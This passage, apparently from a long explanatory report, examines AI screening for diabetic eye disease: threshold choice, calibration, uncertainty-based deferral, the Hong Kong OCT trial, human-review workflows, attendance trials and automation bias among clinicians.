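Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 finds 15 more cases and adds 63 false referrals, about four for each extra case. Lowering it again to 0.3 finds only seven more cases and adds 180 false referrals, about 26 for each extra case. The ratio rises because the remaining cases look increasingly like healthy eyes.

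One way to choose a threshold is to set a minimum sensitivity and take the highest value that meets it. With a minimum of 95%, only the 0.3 threshold qualifies here. *Beyond the Model* compares decision strategies in a similar way, holding each to a sensitivity of 90% or 95% and counting the unnecessary referrals. Without a fixed sensitivity, a method could seem better at finding disease just because it flags more people.

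Another rule is to choose the threshold with the highest Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 0.67, 0.80 and 0.72 at the three thresholds, so this rule gives 0.5. The rule is simple, but it does not account for how rare the disease is or how much worse a missed case is than a false referral. A service that considers one missed case as bad as 30 false referrals should choose 0.3. If only 10 of the 1,000 people had the disease, moving from 0.5 to 0.3 would add about 280 false referrals for each extra case detected, and the same service should stay at 0.5.

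The choice also depends on what the software is for. The Italian triage tool DAIRET, which missed no referable DR in the study described earlier, flagged only 59.5% of people with any DR (95% interval 52.0–66.6%). *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* defends this as a conservative setting because people with mild DR stay in annual screening, where later photographs can show any progression. That is reasonable for patients who return each year.

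### Why a threshold may not carry over

A second clinic might have the same mix of patients but a camera that raises every mid-range score by 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 there would flag everyone who would have scored above 0.3 at the first clinic, so false referrals would triple from 90 to 270. If the camera lowered the scores by 0.2 instead, the software would miss 25 cases rather than 10. The software ranks patients in the same order at both clinics, so the AUC is the same and nobody would notice the problem from it.

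*Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) set each model's threshold to reach at least 85% sensitivity on validation images from ODIR, a public collection of fundus photographs. On other ODIR images, every model fell slightly short, with sensitivity of 79.4–84.8%. On a different collection, APTOS, sensitivity rose to 89.2–99.4%, but specificity was only 15.6–33.2%. Two of the models ranked the APTOS photographs well, with AUCs of 0.907 and 0.920, so a higher threshold would have avoided many of their false alarms.

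A new threshold does not always solve the problem. In *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026), a glaucoma classifier's threshold gave 90% specificity on its developers' own validation images but 26.4% on the REFUGE collection. Choosing a threshold specifically for REFUGE could restore 90% specificity, but sensitivity would then be 70.0%, because the network was worse at telling diseased eyes from healthy ones in those photographs.

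*CalibCause* (2026) separates the two problems for DR grading. It measures agreement with human graders by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large grading errors most. A model trained partly on photographs from the EyePACS collection scored 0.746 on other EyePACS images, while one trained without any scored 0.524. The researchers then adjusted the four cut-points between the second model's five grades to fit 200 labelled EyePACS images, which raised its score to 0.597 and recovered about a third of the loss. Much of the rest probably came from differences in the photographs' appearance and from the smaller training set, since leaving out EyePACS removed about two thirds of the training images.

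A clinic that wants to reset a threshold needs local photographs with reliable grades, including enough from people with the disease. If 10% of 200 patients have referable DR, the clinic has only 20 cases. A threshold that catches 19 of them has an apparent sensitivity of 95%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) tested this kind of adjustment with samples of 48 to 102 images. The researchers drew the sample 200 times and averaged the results, but a clinic would draw only one sample and could get a worse result than the average.

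For authorised products, the clinic may have no choice of threshold, or only a choice between two. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* favours software that gives a continuous severity score, because a programme can then adjust the threshold to its own population. Adjusting the threshold cannot help patients whose photographs produced no score. In the same study, sensitivity was 90.2% among patients who received a diagnosis from the software but 52.7% among all patients.

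### How software can report doubt

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match the share of images that show disease, so that about 80% of images scoring about 0.8 show disease. Classifiers are often not calibrated, so a score of 0.8 may not mean an 80% chance of disease. Developers check calibration by grouping labelled images by score and comparing each group's average score with the share that have the disease. If the two differ, they can fit a curve that converts raw scores into better probabilities. If that curve always rises, the images keep their order, so the AUC does not change.

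Calibration can also fail in a new clinic if the disease is more or less common there, even if the camera and the photographs are identical. Suppose that 80% of patients who score 0.8 have the disease in a clinic where 10% of all patients have it. In a clinic where only 2% of patients have it, about 42% of those with the same score would have the disease.

Another approach is to make several predictions for the same image and see how much they differ. In Monte Carlo dropout, the computer switches off a random part of the network on each run. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) compares 30 such runs with test-time augmentation, in which the network analyses six transformed copies of the image, such as flipped or rotated ones. An ensemble uses several separately trained networks. The predictions for two photographs might both average 0.6, but range from 0.55 to 0.65 for one and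 from 0.2 to 0.95 for the other. The wider spread shows that the second result depends heavily on which version of the network produced it.

Disagreement between predictions matters more when it affects referral. If the predictions vary between no DR and mild DR, the patient does not need a referral either way, but if they vary between mild and moderate, the referral depends on which grade is correct. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) proposes splitting the uncertainty by grade so that software can defer the second kind of case first. The paper tests this with 30 predictions per photograph, using data from a pool of 39,970 photographs.

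A third approach, conformal prediction, returns a set of possible grades instead of one. Developers use labelled images to decide how large the sets must be to contain the correct grade with a chosen frequency, say 90%. A set containing only "no DR" is a clear answer, while "mild or moderate" is a reason to ask a specialist. The 90% holds only on average, and only if new images resemble the labelled ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark covering AMD, DR and glaucoma, reports that sets built directly from the networks' own probabilities contained the correct grade much less often than intended, and that conformal prediction brought the frequency close to the target. However, a program can reach the target by returning very large sets, which would be of little use to a clinic.

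### What deferral gains and costs

If the software in the invented clinic above classifies only people who score below 0.3 or above 0.7 and sends everyone in between to a specialist, it defers 265 people, 22 of whom have referable DR. It classifies 705 of the other 735 correctly (95.9%), compared with 90% of all 1,000 people at a single threshold of 0.5. If the specialist makes no mistakes, the software and specialist together find 97 cases and make 27 false referrals. A single threshold of 0.3 finds the same 97 cases but produces 270 false referrals.

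The gain comes from 265 human readings, so an accuracy figure that leaves out deferred cases means little unless the share deferred is also reported. *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) explicitly compares deferral with lowering the threshold. The researchers point out that any model can avoid missed cases if the threshold is low enough, so a claim that uncertainty estimates prevented missed cases needs that control. On APTOS photographs, deferral kept specificity much higher than a threshold low enough to miss no cases.

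The results of deferral depend on both the uncertainty estimate and the deferral rule. In segmentation, a program can defer the most uncertain pixels within each image, or prioritize those with a probability near 50%, where a small change would move the outline. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* warns that the same uncertainty map may look mediocre under one rule and excellent under another. A manufacturer should therefore test the complete rule that the clinic will use.

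### A detector that flags uncertain OCT scans

*Deep-learning model achieved high diagnostic performance for diabetic macular edema detection* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Nguyen and colleagues of deferral in a working screening programme. They built a DME detector that analyses a whole OCT volume. If it finds DME, it checks whether the swelling involves the centre of the macula, where it threatens sight most.

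Nguyen and colleagues developed and first tested the network on 8,031 volumes from 1,958 adults at five centres in Hong Kong, Singapore and the United States. They trained it on three Hong Kong datasets by federated learning, in which each institution trains a copy on its own patients' scans and shares only the resulting parameters. Averaging these parameters produces a common network without moving any scans. They used the Singaporean and American scans for external testing.

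The detector then ran in real time in a DR screening programme in Vietnam, on 1,473 volumes from 753 people recruited consecutively. It classified each scan as positive, negative or uncertain, and ophthalmologists assessed the uncertain ones. Cheng reports 64 uncertain cases but does not state whether these were scans or people. They would be 4.3% of the scans or 8.5% of the people.

The reported sensitivity for detecting DME was 91.78% (95% interval 86.84–94.36%), and the specificity was 93.06% (91.53–94.49%). The reported accuracy of 93.70% cannot be right if all three figures describe the same scans, because accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity and must lie between them. The midpoint of its interval (91.24–94.01%) is about 92.6%, which is between the two. The detector was worse at judging whether the swelling involved the centre, with a sensitivity of 85.61% and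 a specificity of 79.31%.

Cheng reports one set of accuracy figures, without separate results that include and exclude the uncertain cases, so the benefit of flagging them remains unknown. Suppose the 64 uncertain cases were scans and the detector was right about 93% of the remaining 1,409. If it had been forced to decide on the 64, its accuracy over all the scans would have been about 89% if it got them all wrong and just over 93% if it got them all right. The flags are useful only if the detector would have been wrong about many of the scans it flagged, so a clinic would need to know how many.

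Even with the flags, the detector had a sensitivity of about 92%, so it missed roughly one in twelve cases of DME. The study used one commercial model of OCT scanner, so the share flagged could also change with a different machine.

### Confident mistakes

In the invented clinic, three people with referable DR score below 0.3. Deferral can catch errors only in cases the software flags as uncertain, and it does not flag these three, so they go home with a negative result.

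Artefacts can cause errors without triggering an uncertainty flag. A network learns to separate the kinds of image in its training data and has to fit anything new into those categories. If none of the training images showed a certain kind of shadow, the network may treat it as the nearest thing it has learned, such as a pocket of fluid, and give it a high score. The Swiss fluid detector's false reports of intraretinal fluid in wet AMD, for instance, all had scores of at least 0.946. An ensemble may not help, because networks trained on the same images can all make the same mistake, and the software reports little uncertainty when their predictions agree.

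Some methods are designed to lower a model's confidence when an image is unlike its training data. The RETFound study tested one, SNGP, by training a model on APTOS and evaluating it on DDR, a different collection of photographs. The model's uncertainty estimates did not reliably flag the cases of disease it missed, and the study notes that tests on APTOS alone would have made the model look more robust. Deferring uncertain cases still helped on DDR when the model had been trained on DDR. Uncertainty estimates therefore need testing on new cameras and patients as much as diagnoses do, preferably on images with the dust, reflections and shadows that occur in ordinary clinics.

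### Why use OCT after a photograph

A photograph does not show the swelling in DME, so a service can resolve doubt with OCT, which does. *Artificial intelligence for early detection of diabetes mellitus complications via retinal imaging* cites a false positive rate of up to 42% in the UK screening programme when graders rely on hard exudates as a sign of DME, and notes that Danish guidelines recommend OCT as a second test.

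Better software for photographs does not remove this problem. According to the magazine Retina Today, a classifier that Bressler and colleagues trained on more than 32,000 photographs had a sensitivity of 89.7% and a specificity of 93.2% in one external test. It also relies on exudates, so it can indicate who needs a scan but cannot confirm that there is fluid.

A second test given only to people who are positive on the first can remove false positives, but it cannot find cases the first test missed. In pooled results from *Current Trends in AI and Eye Disease Diagnostics*, software that looked for DME had a sensitivity of 92.6% and a specificity of 91.1% with photographs, and 95.9% and 97.9% with OCT. At those rates, in a group of 1,000 people, 40 of them with DME, the photographs would flag about 37 of the 40 and 85 people without it. If everyone flagged then had an OCT scan, and the two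 tests made independent errors, about 35 people with DME and two without it would be referred to a specialist. Referrals would fall from 122 to 37, but missed cases would rise from three to between four and five.

### The Hong Kong trial

*An AI-Based OCT System to Detect Diabetic Macular Edema* (Zhang, Ran and colleagues, JAMA, published online June 2026) reports a randomised trial of this sequence. The system checks the quality of an OCT scan, looks for DME and flags scans for which its result is uncertain.

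The system first ran in "silent mode", where its output did not affect care, on 1,200 scans from 603 people with diabetes at a hospital triage unit between February 2020 and July 2023. It rejected 86 scans (7.2%) as ungradable and classed 49 of the remaining 1,114 (4.4%) as uncertain. A service using it would have needed a person's judgement or a repeat scan for about one scan in nine. Sensitivity for DME was 98.8% (95% interval 94.5–100%) and specificity was 90.7% (88.7–92.4%).

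The randomised trial ran at several centres between September 2023 and April 2025. It recruited 276 people whom Hong Kong's territory-wide screening programme had referred for suspected DME on the basis of photographs. In the control group, the photograph report alone led to referral. In the other group, participants had an OCT scan, and ophthalmologists decided whether to refer them after reading the photograph report and the software's OCT report. For ethical reasons, all participants then saw a specialist, whose evaluation provided the reference standard.

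The Chinese University of Hong Kong, or CUHK, where the team works, published the counts behind the percentages.

| | Photographs only | Photographs and AI-read OCT |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 139 | 137 |
| Participants with DME | 43 | 41 |
| Referred | 139 | 54 |
| Referred without DME | 96 | 13 |
| Share of referrals without DME (95% interval) | 69.1% (61.0–76.1%) | 24.1% (14.6–37.0%) |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 100% |
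| Specificity (95% interval) | 0% | 86.5% (79.3–92.9%) |

The trial's main measure, the "false-positive referral rate", is the share of referred people who turned out not to have DME. It was 45 percentage points lower with OCT (95% interval 31.9–58.2). Specificity, by contrast, is the share of people without DME who were not referred. Each group happened to include 96 people without DME. Everyone in the trial had already been flagged from photographs, and the control group was referred without a further test, so its specificity was necessarily 0 out of 96 and its sensitivity 100%. That specificity does not apply to photographs in the wider screening population, where most people without DME are never referred.

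The journal abstract gives the share with DME as 30.9% in the OCT group and 29.9% in the control group. CUHK's counts give the reverse, and the counts fit the other published results.

None of the 83 people whom the OCT pathway would have sent home had DME, which is the more important safety result. The published interval for sensitivity, 100% to 100%, makes this result seem more certain than it is. With 41 cases and no misses, a standard exact calculation gives a lower limit of about 91%, so the pathway could miss up to one case in 11. Zhang, Ran and colleagues designed the trial around false referrals. It had to show only that the OCT pathway's false-positive rate was no more than 20 percentage points higher than the control's, which it did easily. Ruling out a small number of missed cases would require a trial with many more people with DME.

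The counts also give some evidence that the uncertainty flag was useful. The software classed 39 people as having DME and 17 as uncertain. Since 41 people had the disease, at least two of them were not among those 39. Treating every uncertain result as negative would therefore have given a sensitivity of 95% at best. Referring everyone who was positive or uncertain would have produced 56 referrals, only two more than the ophthalmologists made.

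In the OCT group, 61% of all participants and 86% of those without DME avoided referral, which does not match CUHK's description of the system as screening out 60% of false-positive referrals. The university also expects waiting times to fall by six months to a year, but the trial could not test this. Every participant saw a specialist whatever the referral decision, so the decisions were effectively hypothetical, as Retina Today points out. Several of the researchers have ties to industry and two hold related patents, according to HealthDay's *AI-OCT-Based System Noninferior for Diabetic Macular Edema Detection* (2026).

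### What a second test adds

In the trial, 137 scans would have saved 83 specialist appointments. Whether that saves money depends on where the scans take place. A hospital clinic would usually scan a patient with suspected DME anyway, so scanning earlier may add little cost. A community screening site would have to buy a scanner, train staff and find time for a second image, and some patients would have to return if the site could not take both images on the same day.

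The second test introduces its own errors. Even with ophthalmologists involved, 13 people without DME would still have gone to a specialist, and in silent mode the system could not grade one scan in 14. Vessel shadows and noise can also cause software errors, as described earlier. The scan checks only for macular oedema, so someone whose photographs show proliferative DR still needs urgent care even if the scan is negative.

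The trial also did not include people with DME whose photographs looked normal. This group may be large, since the experts in the IDx-DR trial missed most cases of central swelling when they graded photographs alone. Scanning everyone would find more of them. *Application of artificial intelligence-based dual-modality analysis* (2022) describes a Chinese community hospital that took photographs and OCT scans of all 600 patients with diabetes in its study. Software found macular oedema on the scans of 57 people and ophthalmologists found it on the scans of 49, so at least eight of the software's positive results were false by the ophthalmologists' standard. Scanning everyone took 600 scans to find about 50 cases, whereas the Hong Kong trial, which started with people whose photographs already looked suspicious, found 41 cases with 137 scans.

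## Where human experts enter the workflow

In the Hong Kong trial, ophthalmologists made every referral decision after reading the software's report. Most screening services have too few specialists for that. Some accept the software's result and have specialists examine only the patients it flags. Others have trained graders look at the flagged photographs first. In trials, people often grade every photograph alongside the software.

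Where human experts enter the workflow affects the workload and the number of missed cases. The table uses the earlier invented clinic of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have referable DR, and software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It assumes that human graders make no mistakes, which makes the last two designs look better than they are.

| Design | Patients whose photographs a person grades | Patients sent to a specialist | Referable cases missed |
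|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous result | 0 | 180 | 10 |
| Triage, with a random check of 10% of negatives | 262 | 91 | 9 |
| Human grading of everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |

Triage here requires 262 readings and avoids 89 specialist appointments. That is worthwhile where graders are easier to find than ophthalmologists, but it hardly changes the number of missed cases.

### Autonomous results with specialist examination of positives

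With an autonomous tool, patients with a positive or unreadable result see a specialist, who is the first expert to look at their eyes. Patients with a negative result go home until their next screening, and nobody reviews their photographs unless the clinic arranges it.

This design is in routine use in the United States. Bonavitacola (2026), in *AAO 2026*, reports a talk by Grayson Armstrong of Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. The group installed cameras with such software in 20 clinics over three years. The patient and the primary care doctor get the result within 30 seconds. Of just over 4,000 examinations so far, 18% were positive, and the software could read 72%.

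If the 18% is a share of readable examinations and the clinics referred everyone without a result, about 1,640 of 4,000 people would need a specialist, roughly two thirds of them because their photographs were unreadable. Better photographs would therefore save these clinics more specialist time than a better classifier. Before installing the cameras, Armstrong's team checked that specialists would accept the referred patients.

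### Triage in Scotland, Singapore and England

Scotland has used software for triage since 2011. *Artificial Intelligence and Corneal Confocal Microscopy* explains that the program, iGradingM, replaces the first human grader. Photographs with suspected DR go to a second-level grader, who decides whether to invite the patient back for screening or refer them to hospital. Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *Diabetic Eye Screening standards* (2026) also cover referral to OCT, so some patients have a scan after human grading.

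The Scottish programme asked for an audit of iGradingM before adopting it. In *Automated grading for diabetic retinopathy*, Fleming, Goatman and colleagues ran the software's two components, an image-quality check and a detector of microaneurysms and dot haemorrhages, on photographs of patients from two regional programmes. The software flagged all 180 patients with proliferative diabetic retinopathy and all 324 with referable background retinopathy, an earlier stage. It missed 31 of the 1,130 with referable maculopathy and three of the 1,827 whose photographs were ungradable.

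A result of 180 out of 180 is still compatible with a true miss rate of about 2%. The maculopathy misses may have occurred because the software detects red dots, and an eye can have exudates near the centre of the macula without any red dots that the software recognises. According to the audit, the software would cut manual grading by an estimated 36.3%, so people would still grade almost two thirds of patients.

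A deep learning successor could reduce that share. Retinal Physician reports that human graders would need to see only about 44% of screening episodes, with a sensitivity of 96.6% for any observable disease. The rate in the older audit was 63.7%. The two figures come from different patients and periods, so the new software may not explain the whole difference. The 44% is also a projection from 11 years of stored photographs.

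Singapore has deployed SELENA+ nationally in a triage system that *Retinal Physician* calls "semiautomated", with human graders keeping a role. The country's screening programme is the second largest national one, after the United Kingdom's, according to *Teleophthalmology and retina*. Economists estimated from a model, not from the programme's accounts, that this design would reduce screening costs by 20%.

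England has studied triage in detail but has not adopted it. Researchers evaluated a design in which software replaces the first-level grader, using 20,258 consecutive screening episodes. People grade every set of photographs that the software flags, plus a random 10% of the sets it passes. The researchers found this design cost-effective. The possible saving of £8–10 million a year mentioned earlier is about £4 for each of the 2.2 million people screened.

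Zhelev, Peters and colleagues' *Automated grading to replace level 1 graders*, the 2021 review for the UK National Screening Committee, considered the same change. The committee's later account, *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026), describes the evidence at that time as promising but insufficient for widespread use. In May 2026 the committee still did not recommend automated grading, but it opened a consultation on newer evidence. AOP's *UK National Screening Committee consults on use of AI* (2026) reports that this evidence supports testing the software in working NHS services to find out how it affects patients, staff and costs. The English workload and cost figures therefore still describe a hypothetical service.

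The programme's surveillance clinics in England, which follow people who need closer monitoring than routine screening provides, now use OCT scans to decide who should go to hospital. The Ophthalmologist's *Keeping an Eye on Diabetes* estimates that this avoids roughly 120,000 unnecessary hospital appointments a year and saves £76 per patient. If the £76 applies to each avoided appointment, the total is about £9 million a year, similar to the projected saving from automated grading.

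### What a 10% check of negatives can find

Suppose the software gives 100,000 people a negative result but misses referable disease in 500 of them (0.5%). If graders check a random 10%, they will see photographs of 10,000 people, including about 50 of the 500. The other 450 or so keep their negative results until their next screening, which in England may be one or two years away.

The check measures the miss rate well. Chance variation would usually put the number of missed cases in the sample between 36 and 64, so the programme could estimate the rate at roughly 0.4% to 0.6%. But the check is an inefficient way to find missed patients, because it takes 200 readings to find each one. To find half of the 500 missed cases, graders would have to read half of the negatives, which would use up much of the time the software was meant to save.

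Random checks give much less information about the most dangerous misses. If 10 of the 500 people have proliferative DR, the sample will contain one of them on average, and there is about a 35% chance that it will contain none. A programme could therefore have sent all ten home without finding any of them in its sample.

Graders could instead check the negatives with the highest scores, just below the operating threshold. If 60% of the missed cases were in the top-scoring tenth, the same 10,000 readings would find 300 of them. But this would not show how many cases the software had missed among people with low scores, including those it had scored lowest. A programme could divide the readings between the two methods, but its estimate of the overall miss rate would be less precise.

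All these numbers depend on graders recognising disease whenever they see it. If graders overlooked one case in ten, they would find 45 cases in the random sample instead of 50, and the programme would underestimate its miss rate.

### Human grading of every image

Having people grade every image saves no grading work, so it suits trials and the first months of a new service better than permanent use. How this affects patients depends on whether the grading happens before or after they get a result.

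In Google's trial in Thailand, described earlier, specialists read every image as a safety measure. *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues, 2024) sets out the plan for a trial that used a different order. Patients in one group heard the software's result immediately, and ophthalmology residents (doctors training as specialists) graded the same photographs later. If a resident saw referable disease in a patient the software had passed, a senior grader reviewed the photographs. If the senior grader agreed, staff contacted the patient and advised a visit to the eye clinic.

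This arrangement protects people the software misses without delaying those it flags. The extra review did not cancel false alarms, so people who received one still had to travel to hospital. The arrangement also depends on reaching patients after they have left, and according to the same protocol, some older and poorer patients in the region have little or no access to a telephone.

### Clinician correction of OCT measurements

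When software measures fluid or retinal layers, the clinician checks the outlines it draws as well as the resulting number. If an outline does not follow the tissue, the clinician redraws it and the software recalculates the measurement.

Few clinics have time to check every B-scan. Thirty patients with one scan of 49 B-scans each produce 1,470 B-scans, and checking them at three seconds each would take more than an hour. Clinicians are therefore likely to look at a few B-scans, or only at scans where the measurement has changed. Software could also flag for expert review only the scans it classes as uncertain, as the DME detector that Cheng describes did.

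A clinician can catch gross errors with a quick look, such as the fluid that software outlined in impossible places on the Newcastle scans. The subtler errors in the Moorfields scans would be much harder to notice, because the clinician would have to compare the outlines from both visits side by side.

Correcting scans by hand can also create a false change, because automatic and hand-corrected measurements of the same retina often differ. If a clinician corrects the scan from one visit but not the next, the retina may seem to have thickened or thinned between visits. Applying the same checks to both scans avoids most of this problem. Keeping the original measurement next to the corrected one lets a later reader see what the clinician changed.

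### Delay as a safety cost of review

Human review takes time, and some patients who leave the clinic never come back. The Tanzanian trial, published in The Lancet Global Health in 2026, shows how large that loss can be. Researchers randomly assigned 2,378 people at 24 hospitals to screening with SELENA+ or to the standard pathway. In both groups, a trained photographer took two photographs of each eye after drops had widened the pupils.

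In the standard pathway, staff took the photographs back to the referral hospital on a laptop and a resident graded them. Patients usually received their result by phone or text message two to four weeks after screening. Patients in the software group received their result immediately and then had face-to-face counselling. Staff used the same counselling script in both groups.

Among people with referable DR, 35.9% of the software group reached a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the standard group, according to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*. Those who attended took an average of 10.9 days in the software group and 36.9 days in the standard group, a difference of 26 days, which is about as long as the usual wait for a grade.

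Certified British graders decided who had referable diabetic retinopathy, regardless of what the software or the resident had reported. A patient whose disease the software missed therefore still counted in the denominator, and would normally have counted as not attending. This makes the comparison more useful than one limited to referred patients, because each pathway's figure reflects both missed cases and missed appointments.

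The trial cannot separate the effect of getting a fast result from the effect of talking to someone in person. The eight-week limit also ran from the day of screening, so people who waited four weeks for a result had only four weeks left to attend. A later cut-off might have narrowed the gap. Even with the software, almost two thirds of people with referable DR had not seen a specialist within eight weeks.

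Human review can grade more accurately than software but still result in fewer patients reaching a specialist if it delays referral. Suppose 100 people have referable DR. Software alone finds 90 of them, and 40% of those attend, so 36 reach a specialist. A slower human review finds all 100, but only 20% attend, so 20 reach one. The attendance rates are invented but close to the Tanzanian ones. In a service with reliable contact details and nearby appointments, a short delay might cause very few patients to miss their appointments, and the ten extra cases found by human review would then matter more.

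A Rwandan trial called RAIDERS gives a better idea of the effect of speed alone. It enrolled 275 people whom software had flagged for referral. One group of 136 received the result immediately in a colour-coded report, while the other 139 waited three to five days for human grading and then heard by text message and phone. In *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026) report that 51.5% of the first group attended their referral appointment, compared with 39.6% of the second. Because the groups were small, the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 24 percentage points.

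*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports ACCESS, the randomised trial in young people mentioned earlier. Researchers assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 either to an autonomous examination at their diabetes clinic or to a referral to an eye care provider, with scripted education about why the examination mattered. All 81 people in the autonomous group completed the examination, which is unsurprising because they had it on the spot. In the referral group, 18 of 82 completed one within six months.

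The software reported disease in 25 people, and 16 of them (64%) then saw an eye care provider. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the control group, but the 25 had just learned that they might have eye disease, while the control group had only been told to have a routine check.

The software had an estimated sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9% when compared with a retina specialist's review of the photographs. These figures imply that about 15 of the 25 positive results were false, so some of the 16 visits may have been unnecessary. They also imply only about ten true cases, so the real sensitivity could be as low as 69%. The software did not have FDA clearance for this age group, and the authors' affiliations include its maker, Digital Diagnostics.

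Leigh and colleagues combined ACCESS and RAIDERS with four non-randomised studies. The Tanzanian results came too late for their search, which ended in February 2025.

| Study | Comparison pathway | Attended, software | Attended, comparison | Other help in the software pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS, US | Routine referral of everyone | 64% | 22% | Education, given to both groups |
| US adults | Routine referral of everyone | 55.4% | 18.7% | Phone call to book the appointment |
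| US, remote grading | Human grading | 35.5% | 12.0% | None reported |
| China | Human grading | 77.8% | 58.4% | Report with treatment advice |
| RAIDERS, Rwanda | Human grading | 51.5% | 39.6% | None reported |
| Thailand | Human grading | 89.1% | 70.9% or 77.3% | Text reminders |

On average, patients in the software pathways were 1.89 times as likely to attend (95% interval 1.18–3.03). The largest gains came where clinics had previously referred everyone with diabetes, and where attendance had been poor. Leigh and colleagues rate the certainty of the average estimate as low because results varied so much between studies. They also give the Thai comparison figure as 70.9% in one place and 77.3% in another.

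The average gain is one additional completed referral for about every four patients referred, not every four screened as the paper says, because the percentages are shares of people referred. If 18% of patients tested positive, as in the Boston clinics, the gain would be roughly one for every 23 people screened.

Leigh and colleagues note that a grader at the clinic or a specialist on a live video link could, like software, give patients a result during the visit. The argument against delay therefore supports any method that gets results to patients sooner. Software is the cheapest such method where graders are scarce.

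### From attendance to sight

None of the three randomised trials showed that software saves sight. RAIDERS measured attendance, and ACCESS measured completed examinations and follow-up visits. Cleland and colleagues' protocol states that the Tanzanian trial was too small to test whether more people received treatment or kept better vision.

A specialist visit protects sight only if the clinic can treat the disease and the patient returns for treatment. The Tanzanian referral hospital had OCT, laser treatment and anti-VEGF injections. At a hospital with none of these, doubling attendance would mainly lengthen the queue. Retinal Physician cites the Wilson and Jungner criteria, a long-standing set of conditions for screening, which require treatment facilities to be in place before screening begins.

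The evidence that screening reduces blindness comes largely from programmes with human graders. In Stockholm, mobile teams began photographing the retinas of people with diabetes in 1990, and ophthalmologists read the photographs. *Teleophthalmology and retina* credits the programme with a 45% fall in the incidence of blindness, though better diabetes care could account for part of the fall. If software finds as much disease and brings more patients to the same treatment, it should prevent at least as much blindness. That inference is reasonable, but nobody has yet tested it in a randomised trial large enough to settle the question.

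### Arguments about fully autonomous use

Supporters of autonomous tools compare them with the care patients would otherwise get. Fewer than two thirds of American adults with diabetes get the recommended eye examinations, according to Retinal Physician, and in ACCESS fewer than a quarter of the control group completed one. For someone who would have had no examination, software that misses one case in ten is a large improvement. Requiring an expert to read every photograph could leave that person unexamined, because the experts are not available.

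Opponents of removing all human review can point to the patients whom the software wrongly passes. Some of them may not return for their next screening, and a human reader might also have noticed another eye disease. These objections are stronger in England, where patients would otherwise get a trained grader and regular quality checks. Removing all human review there would save work but put that protection at risk.

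Patients' views of the software depend partly on the setting and the questions researchers ask. Retinal Physician reports that surveys of patients and practitioners in the English programme found support for software, provided that people continue to oversee it and results are communicated clearly to patients. The magazine says the same of low-resource settings, but the study it cites, RAIDERS, had attendance as its main outcome.

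Participants in a separate Rwandan study were more enthusiastic. Over 99% were satisfied with software screening, and more than 63% preferred it to human graders, according to Orbis, the eye charity whose Cybersight AI tool the clinics used. In two focus groups in Tanzania, people with diabetes told Cleland and colleagues that they would rather get a result at the screening visit than wait for one.

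Of the young people in ACCESS who had the software examination, 96% were satisfied with it and 85% said they would be likely to choose it next time, compared with 57% who would be likely to choose an eye care provider. None of the nine survey questions was about whether they wanted a person to check the result, so even those who liked the fast examination may have expected a human to look at the photographs afterwards.

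Under the Tanzanian protocol, patients get an immediate result and a person checks it later. A permanent service would probably find it too expensive to have a person grade every photograph, but it could still give immediate results and have graders check a share of the negatives within days. People with a positive result could book their specialist appointment before leaving the clinic, and the service would need to call back only those whose negative result proved wrong.

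## How well reviewers catch the software's errors

A reviewer protects patients from the software's errors only by noticing them and knowing the right answer. *Rationale and design of the RAZORBILL study* (Holz, Abreu-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of 2,286 OCT readings in wet AMD. In 380 of them (16.6%), doctors saw no active disease but a reading centre did. In the Newcastle and Moorfields study described earlier, Hogg and colleagues found that clinicians were right in 81.6% of the cases they classed as inactive, while the software was right in 95.3% of the cases it classed as inactive. A clinician who overrules the software may therefore replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

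### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*. It can lead a reviewer to overlook disease that the software missed or accept disease that it reported wrongly. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, note that a miss is especially dangerous because nothing on the screen prompts a second look. But both kinds of error can get past a reviewer. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers followed the software in 70% of its misses and 76% of its false alarms.

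Anchoring is a related effect in which people who start from a given number or outline tend to adjust it too little. A clinician who corrects the software's outline of a fluid pocket may therefore produce one closer to the software's than they would have drawn from scratch.

Some of the strongest evidence comes from breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

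Reviewers may miss the software's errors partly because they look less at the abnormalities it misses. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the gaze of ten British breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. When the software wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

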